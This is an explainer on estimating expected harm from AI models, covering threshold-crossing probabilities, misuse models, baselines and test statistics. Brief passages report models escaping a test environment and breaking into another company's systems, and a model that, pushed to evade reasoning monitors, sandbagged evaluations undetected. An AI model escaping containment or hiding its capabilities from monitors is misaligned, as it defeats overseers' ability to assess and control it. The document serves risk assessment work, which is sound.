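# Expected-harm estimates for AI models: combining the probability of a dangerous capability with models of misuse and harm

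## The calculation and the ideas behind it

An expected-harm estimate for an AI model is a figure, usually in deaths or dollars per year, for the damage people are likely to do with the model's help. An assessor estimates how likely the model is to have some dangerous ability, how likely people are to misuse it and how much harm would follow, then multiplies the three estimates. Engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear reactors in a similar way since the 1970s. Researchers began applying the method to AI only a few years ago, and they disagree about both the form of the equation and the numbers to put in it.

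The proposal addresses the difficulty of deciding, after testing a new model, whether it has crossed a *capability threshold*. A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. Companies that train the most capable models publish safety frameworks, and most of these contain such thresholds. METR, an organisation that studies the frameworks, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, has a threshold for models that automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets".

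Tests often cannot settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. A success shows that the model has the capability, at least under test conditions, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not draw it out. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

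Small samples add to the uncertainty. One cyber test that Anterola and colleagues rely on is a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete all 32 steps in any of its ten attempts, but the usual exact 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate runs from zero to about 31%. Success on this test also rises with the amount of text that testers let the model process, and has not yet levelled off, so a model that fails with one text budget may succeed with a larger one.

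### What a verdict leaves out

Assessors test two invented models, A and B, against a capability threshold for carrying out major cyberattacks from start to finish. They judge that the probability of having this ability is 5% for A and 45% for B. Each figure is a *threshold-crossing probability*, which is the probability, given the evidence so far, that a model has the ability a capability threshold describes. A developer that records whether each model has more likely than not crossed the threshold will write "not crossed" for both.

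Yet if the probabilities are sound, the developer has a 5% chance of being wrong about A and a 45% chance of being wrong about B. New evidence that moved B from 45% to 55% would bring in the full set of safeguards, while evidence that moved A from 5% to 45%, a much larger change, would alter nothing. Reversing the burden of proof does not help much, because if the developer counts a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule the ability out, both models get the safeguards and the record again omits the difference between them.

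Binary verdicts can make good triggers for safeguards. Anterola and colleagues otherwise reason in terms of expected harm, but they want to keep the lowest trigger for cyber safeguards binary: the safeguards apply once a model's completion rate on the 32-step network attack is statistically distinguishable from zero. Anyone who proposed another cut-off, such as 5%, would have to defend it against companies with an interest in a different one. Zero is easier to defend because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and then two models released in April of that year did, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. The statistical test is weaker than it sounds, because a single success raises the lower confidence bound they use above zero. Their argument is a fair one for triggers because observers can see a completed attack happen. It doesn't help with assessing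 a model that has never completed the attack but might be able to, which is when a probability is useful.

### Risk, thresholds and baselines

Whether the gap between 5% and 45% matters depends on what is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, the common definition in safety engineering. By that definition, a capability alone is not a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls it a source of risk. A test score is an input to a risk calculation, and the resulting harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and by what route.

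A *risk threshold*, or risk tolerance, is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest the form such a limit could take, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Company thresholds are not always clearly either capability thresholds or risk thresholds. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's September 2025 version depends on whether the model gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching DeepMind's.

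*Expected harm* puts likelihood and severity into one number. It is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, per year:

expected harm = (probability 1 × harm 1) + (probability 2 × harm 2) + …

A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion and a 10% yearly chance of losing $50 million add up to an expected loss of $15 million a year. A regulator can state a risk threshold as an expected value like this, although Koessler and colleagues observe that thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem to be much more common. An expected value alone does not distinguish a small, steady loss from a rare catastrophe.

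Part of the harm would happen without the model, since criminals broke into company networks long before language models existed. The situation without the model is the *baseline*, and *marginal risk* is the risk with the model minus the baseline risk. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues set the baseline at roughly $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A total that included this baseline would give almost no information about any single model.

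### The three-factor formula

Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, write the probability of a harmful outcome as a product:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

If "capability" means the ability that a capability threshold describes, P(capability exists) is the threshold-crossing probability. The remaining factors form a very short *harm model*, a chain of estimated steps from a capability to real-world harm. Multiplying the factors follows from the chain rule of probability and is exact for any scenario that requires every step, if each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

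Multiplying the probability by severity gives the expected harm. Suppose the public can use both A and B. If a model has the dangerous ability, there is a 10% chance that a criminal group uses it for a major attack within a year. Such an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a successful one costs $5 billion. The models and these numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | not crossed | not crossed |
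| Probability that the capability exists | 5% | 45% |
| Probability of misuse in a year, given the capability | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of harm, given misuse | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of the harmful scenario in a year | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Damage if it happens | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $45 million |

The table still includes baseline harm, which would happen without the model. If the same group would have attacked anyway and succeeded 4% of the time on its own, the model raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points. This increase is the model's *uplift*. Marginal expected harm is then $4 million a year for A and $36 million for B. B is still nine times as dangerous as A because, with everything else equal, marginal expected harm is proportional to the probability of crossing the threshold.

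Wisakanto and colleagues present the formula only as an example of a "simplified scenario probability", and they ask assessors to consider how the steps depend on one another and how often opportunities for them arise. For example, a model that clearly has the ability may attract more would-be attackers than one whose ability is in doubt, in which case an assessor who enters 10% for misuse in both cases will be wrong about at least one of them. The formula also treats an ability as something a model either has or lacks, so a model just short of the threshold adds no harm to the estimate, though it would probably help some attackers. In their own method, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities.

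### Frequency, success and damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a different equation:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × damage per success

For misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI may draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. They break down the probability of success by step of the attack. Anterola and colleagues calculate the same product with and without AI for each type of attack, then add up the differences.

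Neither version has a term for whether the capability exists. Murray and colleagues quote the three-factor formula and contrast it with their own procedure, in which a condition does the work of the missing term. They take a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and order the tasks by difficulty. Then they ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can solve, meaning that the model solves it more than nine times in ten and mostly fails on anything harder. How likely is it that a criminal group with full access to that model could, for instance, develop a certain type of malware? Answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty yield a curve from test performance to each quantity in the equation, and an assessor with a new model's score can read the values off the curve. (This is the fifth of six steps in their method.)

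The experts' estimates still include doubt about the model's capability. Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to infer what broader abilities a model with a given test score would have, so doubt about how test results carry over to the real world is mixed with doubts about attackers and defences. The calculation treats the score itself as known. If the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, the curve gives the risk for a weaker model than the one on the market.

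The two approaches are compatible, because the law of total probability joins them:

expected harm = sum over all capability levels of P(level, given the evidence) × expected harm at that level

Murray and colleagues' method gives the expected harm at each capability level. The simplest version of P(level, given the evidence) is the threshold-crossing probability, which uses only two levels, above and below the threshold. Using more levels would also account for a model that falls slightly short of the threshold.

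The three-factor formula gives a probability, whereas multiplying attempts per year by their success rate gives an expected number of events per year, which can exceed one. For rare events, the two results are nearly the same. If 100 groups each make two independent attempts a year and one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, the expected number is ten a year, and counting the damage only once would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of ten. Frequencies are therefore the natural choice for common crimes such as ransomware and fraud. The three-factor formula is better suited to a single catastrophe that might not be possible.

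### From reactors to AI models

Both equations come from *probabilistic risk assessment*, an engineering method that breaks an accident into steps, gives each a probability and combines them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An official study in 1957 had examined how bad a reactor accident could be but paid little attention to how likely one was. In 1972 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate both. The commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy, asking "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

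Rasmussen's team lacked evidence in much the same way that AI assessors do. Comparable American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, which was far too short a record to show how rare a meltdown is. The risks therefore "had to be estimated, rather than measured". The team used event trees, which start from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. For the safety systems themselves, it used fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. The team had data on these causes. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year for a country with 100 reactors. It left society at large to judge whether such a risk was acceptable.

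Strong criticism of the calculations led the NRC to set up an outside review in 1977. According to an NRC history, the data were thin, and the executive summary presented the very low probabilities with too much confidence. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) says that the Commission eventually disavowed the summary, and that the study seemed likely to become irrelevant until a major reactor accident renewed interest in it.

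The method cannot be applied to AI unchanged. Rasmussen's team knew that a reactor contains radioactive fuel, and it had failure records for the parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network cannot be broken down into components with known failure rates. The assessor also may not know whether the model has the dangerous capability, so an AI estimate needs to include the probability that it does, a factor the nuclear calculation did not need.

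A fairly small group of people argues for such estimates in AI. The organisation SaferAI is behind the work of Murray and colleagues and of Touzet and colleagues, and Wisakanto and Murray both co-wrote Jackson's paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. They object that the benchmarks used in current practice show at best whether a capability exists, not how likely or how damaging its use would be. A figure in deaths or dollars would let people compare AI risks with one another and with those of other industries. Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators compare developers' results with tolerances set in advance. Murray and colleagues add that people can notice when a number is wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers have to review it, whereas a forecast of "significant" uplift is compatible with almost any outcome.

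The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what would qualify. Koessler and colleagues, who are more cautious than most, consider present risk estimates highly unreliable and would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

The assessor first specifies the model, the *release condition* (who can use it and under what safeguards), the kind of harm, the period and the baseline for comparison. Next, the assessor estimates the probability that the model crosses the capability threshold and then, assuming it does, the number of attempts at misuse, their success rate and the damage. The assessor multiplies these and carries their uncertainty through to the result. A regulator or the developer sets a limit, perhaps based on those used in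 nuclear power and aviation, and the assessor compares the estimate with it. The assessor then tests whether the estimate is reliable, and the developer decides how much weight to give it when choosing what to do with the model.

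## Specifying what is to be estimated

Before giving a number, the assessor writes down exactly what it refers to, including the capability, the people who might misuse it, and their targets and means. Each choice can change the result greatly. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses for 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion baseline that Anterola and colleagues use. The FBI counts only losses that victims report to it, while the larger figure covers the whole world and includes unreported losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. If an assessor expects a model to raise cybercrime by 2%, the extra harm is about $330 million using the FBI figure and $10 billion using the larger one.

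### The capability and its users

A capability can be defined by what a model does by itself or by how much it improves what people do. OpenAI's cyber thresholds use the first definition, and testers can check them with computers alone. The lower biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the second. A model meets it by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic technical background. This definition is closer to the harm, but testing it properly means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Murray and colleagues note that such studies take a lot of resources and go out of date quickly, because each one covers a particular model.

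The same help from a model adds more to some people's ability to cause harm than to others'. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures an attacker's expertise, money and equipment as rungs on a ladder. A state or criminal organisation starts with many rungs and a novice with few, and a model matters only if it supplies missing ones. The argument for estimating harm from novices is that there are far more of them and they have the most to learn. Experts are fewer, but they need less help and could do more with it. An estimate that covers only one group omits the harm the other could cause.

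### Choosing scenarios

A scenario consists of an actor, a target and a means of attack. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues use five classes of actor defined by the research organisation RAND, which range from amateur hackers to the most capable states. They take targets from government lists of critical sectors, such as health care and finance, and means of attack from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Combining the three lists gives 560 scenarios.

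They then shorten the list by using historical data to see which combinations are common and by dropping implausible ones. For example, amateurs rarely attack well-guarded military targets. Among the rest, they look for scenarios in which a language model would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often or make a new kind of attack possible. Cyber experts check the selection. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), ends up with nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs and ransomware attacks on small firms.

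Biological risk needs a smaller grid of scenarios. Anterola and colleagues fix the target as the civilian population and vary only the actor and the means. They find that the novice scenario matches the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but that no Google DeepMind threshold corresponds to the expert-team scenario.

Nine scenarios make up less than 2% of the 560 combinations, though they presumably carry much more than 2% of the risk. Treating their sum as the total would understate the risk. Suppose the chosen scenarios add up to $40 million a year and cover half of all cyber harm, for which the limit is $50 million. The model would appear to be within the limit, but the true figure would be $80 million. Murray and colleagues therefore ask assessors who set limits to work out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents.

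A selection based on history also tends to leave out whatever AI makes possible for the first time. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias and give the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with self-spreading AI programs. In December 2025, they argued that such novelties would probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No scenario built around a human attacker would have included that. The incident weakens the case for leaving out unprecedented events, though it doesn't prove that they make up much of the harm.

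Gaps also occur inside a scenario. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 19%. A third route of the same kind, which the assessor hasn't thought of, would make it 27%. Risk analysts can add a "leak" term to account for unmodelled routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

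Some errors make the estimate too high instead. Stolen passwords may be the first stage of a ransomware attack, so an assessor who adds separate totals for password theft and ransomware may count some harm twice. Anterola and colleagues treat their scenarios as separate, and they also assume that AI gives defenders no help. Even an estimate that covers only some attacks can therefore exceed the net harm.

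Company frameworks offer limited help in finding what an estimate has missed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises them for fixing a few risk areas in advance without a process for identifying others. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. The assessor can at least publish the discarded combinations and give a rough figure for them, since leaving them out amounts to an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly too low.

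### Release condition, period and unit

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, points out that the same model's risk can change with the conditions of its deployment. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and less than 1 for vetted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The same model may therefore be acceptable for internal use but not for public use. Anterola and colleagues assumed the multiplier's values, so the structure is more useful than the specific numbers.

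The release condition should also cover theft, because a thief who gets the weights can use the model about as freely as someone who downloads an open model. Leaving theft out of an estimate for vetted access amounts to assuming that the weights will not be stolen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes stolen models in its definition of misuse risk.

Murray and colleagues use a period of one year, which matches annual crime statistics and is short enough for the assessor to treat attackers and defences as roughly stable. A one-year period suits open-weight models less well, because the developer cannot recall the weights and users keep modifying them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow later. For such a model, separate estimates for the first, second and third years would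 give a regulator more information than a first-year estimate alone.

Assessors usually measure harm in dollars for cybercrime and in deaths for biological attacks. A single unit would let them add up all the harm, but they would have to put a price on a life. US agencies do this with the "value of a statistical life". Anterola and colleagues avoid converting deaths from biological attacks to dollars because people can dispute the conversion.

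The assessor also has to say whether the figure is a yearly total or refers to single events. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the yearly cyber harm in Anterola and colleagues' model comes from far smaller crimes, so a total above $1 billion a year does not necessarily meet the legal definition. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance, says that the company's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so the word "catastrophic" does not specify the unit even within one company.

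### Three baselines

The baseline probably causes the most trouble. OpenAI measures its lower biological threshold against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world "without generative AI". The two baselines are almost the same for 2021, when few people used generative AI, but they diverge over time. Read strictly, OpenAI's wording holds all tools at their 2021 state, while Google's removes only generative AI and allows other tools to improve. If ordinary laboratory equipment has become easier to use since 2021, a comparison with OpenAI's baseline would count part of that improvement as the model's effect.

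Both baselines have the advantage of not changing when a competitor releases a model, but they describe a world that nobody can observe any longer. Murray and colleagues, whose baseline is also a world without language models, rely heavily on historical rates of attack. Current crime figures already include crimes committed with AI, so the usable data for this baseline get older every year.

The third option is to compare a new model with those already available, because withholding the new model prevents little harm if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, takes a similar view in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which describes safety frameworks as most valuable for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

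Companies have taken up the idea. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models in at least six companies' frameworks. Microsoft, for instance, counts available open-weight models among existing tools. OpenAI and Google use two baselines each. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, then considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, so these rules may change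 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

According to Williams and colleagues, the claim that a second dangerous model adds little risk assumes that attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. The first assumption can easily fail, because a terrorist may simply use the best-known model. Its developer would then add real risk by weakening its safeguards. A developer relying on this claim also has to judge the abilities and safeguards of a competitor's model from outside, when companies struggle to judge their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections while still unsure whether the model needed them.

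It is also hard to decide whether to count models that competitors have not yet released. Koessler and colleagues warn that if these models are counted, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### How the baseline drifts

Total risk can climb even if every comparison is accurate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how models that each look safe as an increment can together become unacceptably dangerous. In the invented series below, five developers release one model each, and a regulator accepts any model that adds fewer than ten expected deaths a year.

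| Most dangerous model available | Expected deaths per year | Added over the previous model | Added over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| First | 108 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 117 | 9 | 17 |
| Third | 125 | 8 | 25 |
| Fourth | 134 | 9 | 34 |
| Fifth | 143 | 9 | 43 |

All five models pass if the regulator compares each with the one before it, but the second already fails when compared with a world without AI. The fifth developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would save only nine lives a year, so no developer is held responsible for the 43 deaths.

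Developers can also pass the test by releasing models in smaller steps. A developer whose next model would add 12 deaths could instead release two models that add six each. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, makes this objection and adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

A percentage limit is even worse, because the increases compound. If each model may add 10% to the risk left by the last, 100 expected deaths become 161 after five models and 259 after ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and calls the practice a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases. Koessler and colleagues want marginal risk stated in absolute terms for a different reason: a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

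The fixed baseline has the opposite fault when somebody adds up the models' figures. The last column of the table sums to 127, though AI has raised the yearly toll by only 43, because each model's figure includes harm that its predecessors already made possible. One remedy is a *risk budget*, a total permitted risk divided among its sources. For a single model, the better main figure is the increase over a world without generative AI, which shows how far the danger has risen. It is best reported alongside the increase over available models, which shows what this developer's decision can still change.

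### The running example

The calculation in the following sections uses a fictional model, Model C, with these specifications:

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Capability | raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza |
| Actors | individuals and small groups with about that level of training |
| Target and means | the general population, through a deliberately caused epidemic |
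| Release condition | publicly available, with safeguards |
| Period | one year |
| Area | worldwide |
| Unit of harm | deaths |
| Baseline | the same year without generative AI |

STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The capability comes from a bioterrorism model by Halstead and Righetti, which Murray and colleagues cite. The later steps also use numbers from it. Model C is hypothetical, and the example is not evidence about whether any real model has this capability.

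The assessor needs to know the starting share of capable students as well as the increase, because the same rise of ten percentage points can be a large or small relative change. A rise from 1% to 11% multiplies the number of capable students by eleven, while a rise from 40% to 50% increases it by a quarter. The students stand in for possible attackers, whom researchers cannot test, and the two groups may differ in skill, patience and access to equipment.

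"Capability" here means what Model C can do without its safeguards. The assessor accounts for the safeguards later, when estimating how many attackers get useful help. Counting them at both stages would make the model look safer than it is. The specification covers only one scenario, so the result will leave out attacks by states and expert teams, and any harm Model C might do through cybercrime.

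## Estimating the probability that a model has the capability

The threshold-crossing probability is the assessor's degree of belief that Model C makes an extra ten in every hundred STEM undergraduates able to produce such a pathogen. Whether it does is a fixed fact, but the assessor doesn't know the answer, so the probability changes as evidence comes in even though the model stays the same. Two assessors who have seen different tests can reasonably put the probability at 10% and 40%.

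The probability that a model has a capability differs from its success rate, although the two are easily confused because both are percentages. GPT-5.5 took over the simulated 32-step corporate network in two of ten attempts, a success rate of 20%. If the capability threshold is being able to complete the attack at all, the probability that the model meets it is practically 100%, because testers saw it succeed twice. If the threshold is completing the attack at least half the time, the probability is about 3%, assuming the assessor initially treated every success rate as equally likely.

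The threshold must also be defined precisely. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower biological threshold. Anthropic also conceded that "many models already" meet the upper threshold, significant help with novel weapons, if the wording is read literally. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed this threshold because it thinks the literal wording does not match the risk. The probability is therefore close to one on the literal reading and much lower on the intended one, and further testing would not change that difference. Model C's threshold avoids this problem because it is stated as a number of percentage points.

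### Updating on a test result

Suppose the assessor starts with a 30% probability that Model C has the capability. This starting figure is the *prior*. Testers then run a test that misses the capability 20% of the time when a model has it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a model lacks it. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers into a new probability, and it is easiest to follow with counts. Of 1,000 models in Model C's position, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not:

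| | Has the capability | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 240 | 35 | 275 |
| Tests negative | 60 | 665 | 725 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If Model C tests negative, it is one of the 725 models in the second row, of which 60 have the capability. The probability falls from 30% to about 8%:

P(capability | negative) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.725 ≈ 8%

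If the model tests positive, the probability that it has the capability rises to 240 out of 275, or about 87%. With the other factors unchanged, a negative result lowers the expected-harm estimate by nearly three quarters.

A second negative result from an unrelated test with the same error rates would lower the probability to about 2%. But if the two tests share a weakness, for example because Model C refuses to answer this kind of question in both, the probability stays near 8%, and more tests with the same weakness would barely lower it.

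### When the test misses more

The 20% miss rate is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. The table shows how the probability that Model C has the capability changes as the miss rate rises, with the prior and the false-alarm rate held fixed.

| Miss rate | Probability after a negative result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 89% |
| 20% | 8% | 87% |
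| 40% | 15% | 84% |
| 60% | 21% | 77% |
| 80% | 27% | 63% |
| 95% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, models with the capability fail the test exactly as often as models without it, so the result leaves the assessor's estimate at the prior.

Refusals are one of several things that raise the miss rate. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, refusals tended to lower the model's scores in expert testing and in some of the automated biology tests. For several of those scores, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic believes the effect on its conclusions is not significant.

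A tight limit on computing also makes a model look less able than it is. On the simulated network attack, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The tester's skill matters too. Anthropic's in-house science fellows, who also tried to misuse Mythos 5.1, found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

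Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to allow for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, Astra could underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the result does not show that Astra sandbags unasked. But it does make it risky to apply a miss rate measured on weaker models to a stronger one, because the ability to hide a capability may grow along with the capability being tested.

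An assessor who is unsure about the miss rate can average over its possible values. Suppose there is a 75% chance that testers prompted Model C well, with a miss rate of 20%, and a 25% chance that something went wrong and the miss rate was 80%. The average miss rate is 35%, and after a negative result the probability that Model C has the capability is about 14%.

False alarms matter too, mostly after a positive result. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, which is much better evidence that it has the capability.

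Written biology tests have a different weakness, since a model can do well on paper without being much help in a laboratory. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, passing the mark of 0.80 on both, and 0.58 on a virology quiz on which experts average 0.22. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the lower biological threshold. That caution is reasonable if such tests often give false alarms about a model's usefulness in a laboratory. If the false-alarm rate were 40% instead of 5%, a positive result would raise the probability that Model C has the capability from 30% to only 46%.

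### What ten attempts can show

Applying Bayes' rule requires a miss rate, and when a model attempts a test several times, that rate depends partly on luck. Confidence intervals show how much luck could matter. Anterola and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the lowest and highest true success rates that are still reasonably compatible with a result. For two successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A model at the lower end would succeed two or more times in only one of every 40 such tests, and a model at the upper end would succeed two or fewer times just as rarely.

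| Model | Completions of the 32-step attack | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5 on this measure. The difference is suggestive, but if two equally able models had eight successes between them in 20 attempts, the split would be at least this uneven about 17% of the time. Both models also completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found three completions in ten attempts, half as many as the later one. Anterola and colleagues use the 60% rate in their estimate of cyber harm, but the true rate could easily be 30% or 80%.

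Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but ten failures and no successes cannot establish that. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. That chance is 35% at a true success rate of 10%, and still 11% at 20%. Testers would need 72 failures without a success to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%. Opus 4.6 also completed only 16 steps on average, which is further evidence that it is weaker than the two later models.

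These probabilities are miss rates, so they can be used directly in Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 30% prior probability that a model can complete the attack, and that a model without the ability never completes it by accident. If a capable model succeeds on 20% of attempts, ten failures reduce the probability to about 4%. If it succeeds on only 5%, they reduce it to about 20%. The test can therefore largely rule out a reliable attacker but does little to rule out an unreliable one, which could still do damage if criminals can afford to run it hundreds of times.

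One success in ten attempts puts the lower end of the interval at 0.25%, which is enough to set off the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose. The result therefore depends partly on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Anterola and colleagues recognize part of this problem and want the number of attempts and the text budget fixed in advance.

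Tests that use people have even smaller samples. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise by having five teams of biologists and AI experts plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had only generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The result could hardly have been conclusive with only five teams, because even if both specialist teams had outscored all three others, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten.

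A confidence interval accounts only for this kind of luck, not for problems with the test itself, such as refusals, poor prompting or the gap between a simulated network and a defended one.

### Levels of ability instead of a line

An assessor can add up the expected harm over several levels of ability, including a rise of only five points, instead of asking only whether Model C crosses the threshold. The table gives an invented distribution for Model C after its negative test. The chance of a rise of ten points or more is still 8%, and harm is proportional to the size of the rise.

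| Rise in the share of capable students | Probability | Harm, relative to a ten-point rise | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 10 points | 6% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 20 points | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.25 |

Expected harm is 25% of the harm that a ten-point rise would cause if it were certain. An assessor using only two levels would have put it at 8%, about a third as much. Most of the difference comes from the five-point row, which the threshold excludes. But the fuller method requires the assessor to defend four probabilities instead of one, and tests rarely distinguish neighbouring levels well.

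Anterola and colleagues partly do this for cyberattacks. Their scale of triggers starts with a model helping a person with an attack, then moves to finding software flaws on its own, and ends with breaking into well-defended networks on its own. They also warn that a single scale is too simple. One outside analysis estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but its advantage in finding them was less clear.

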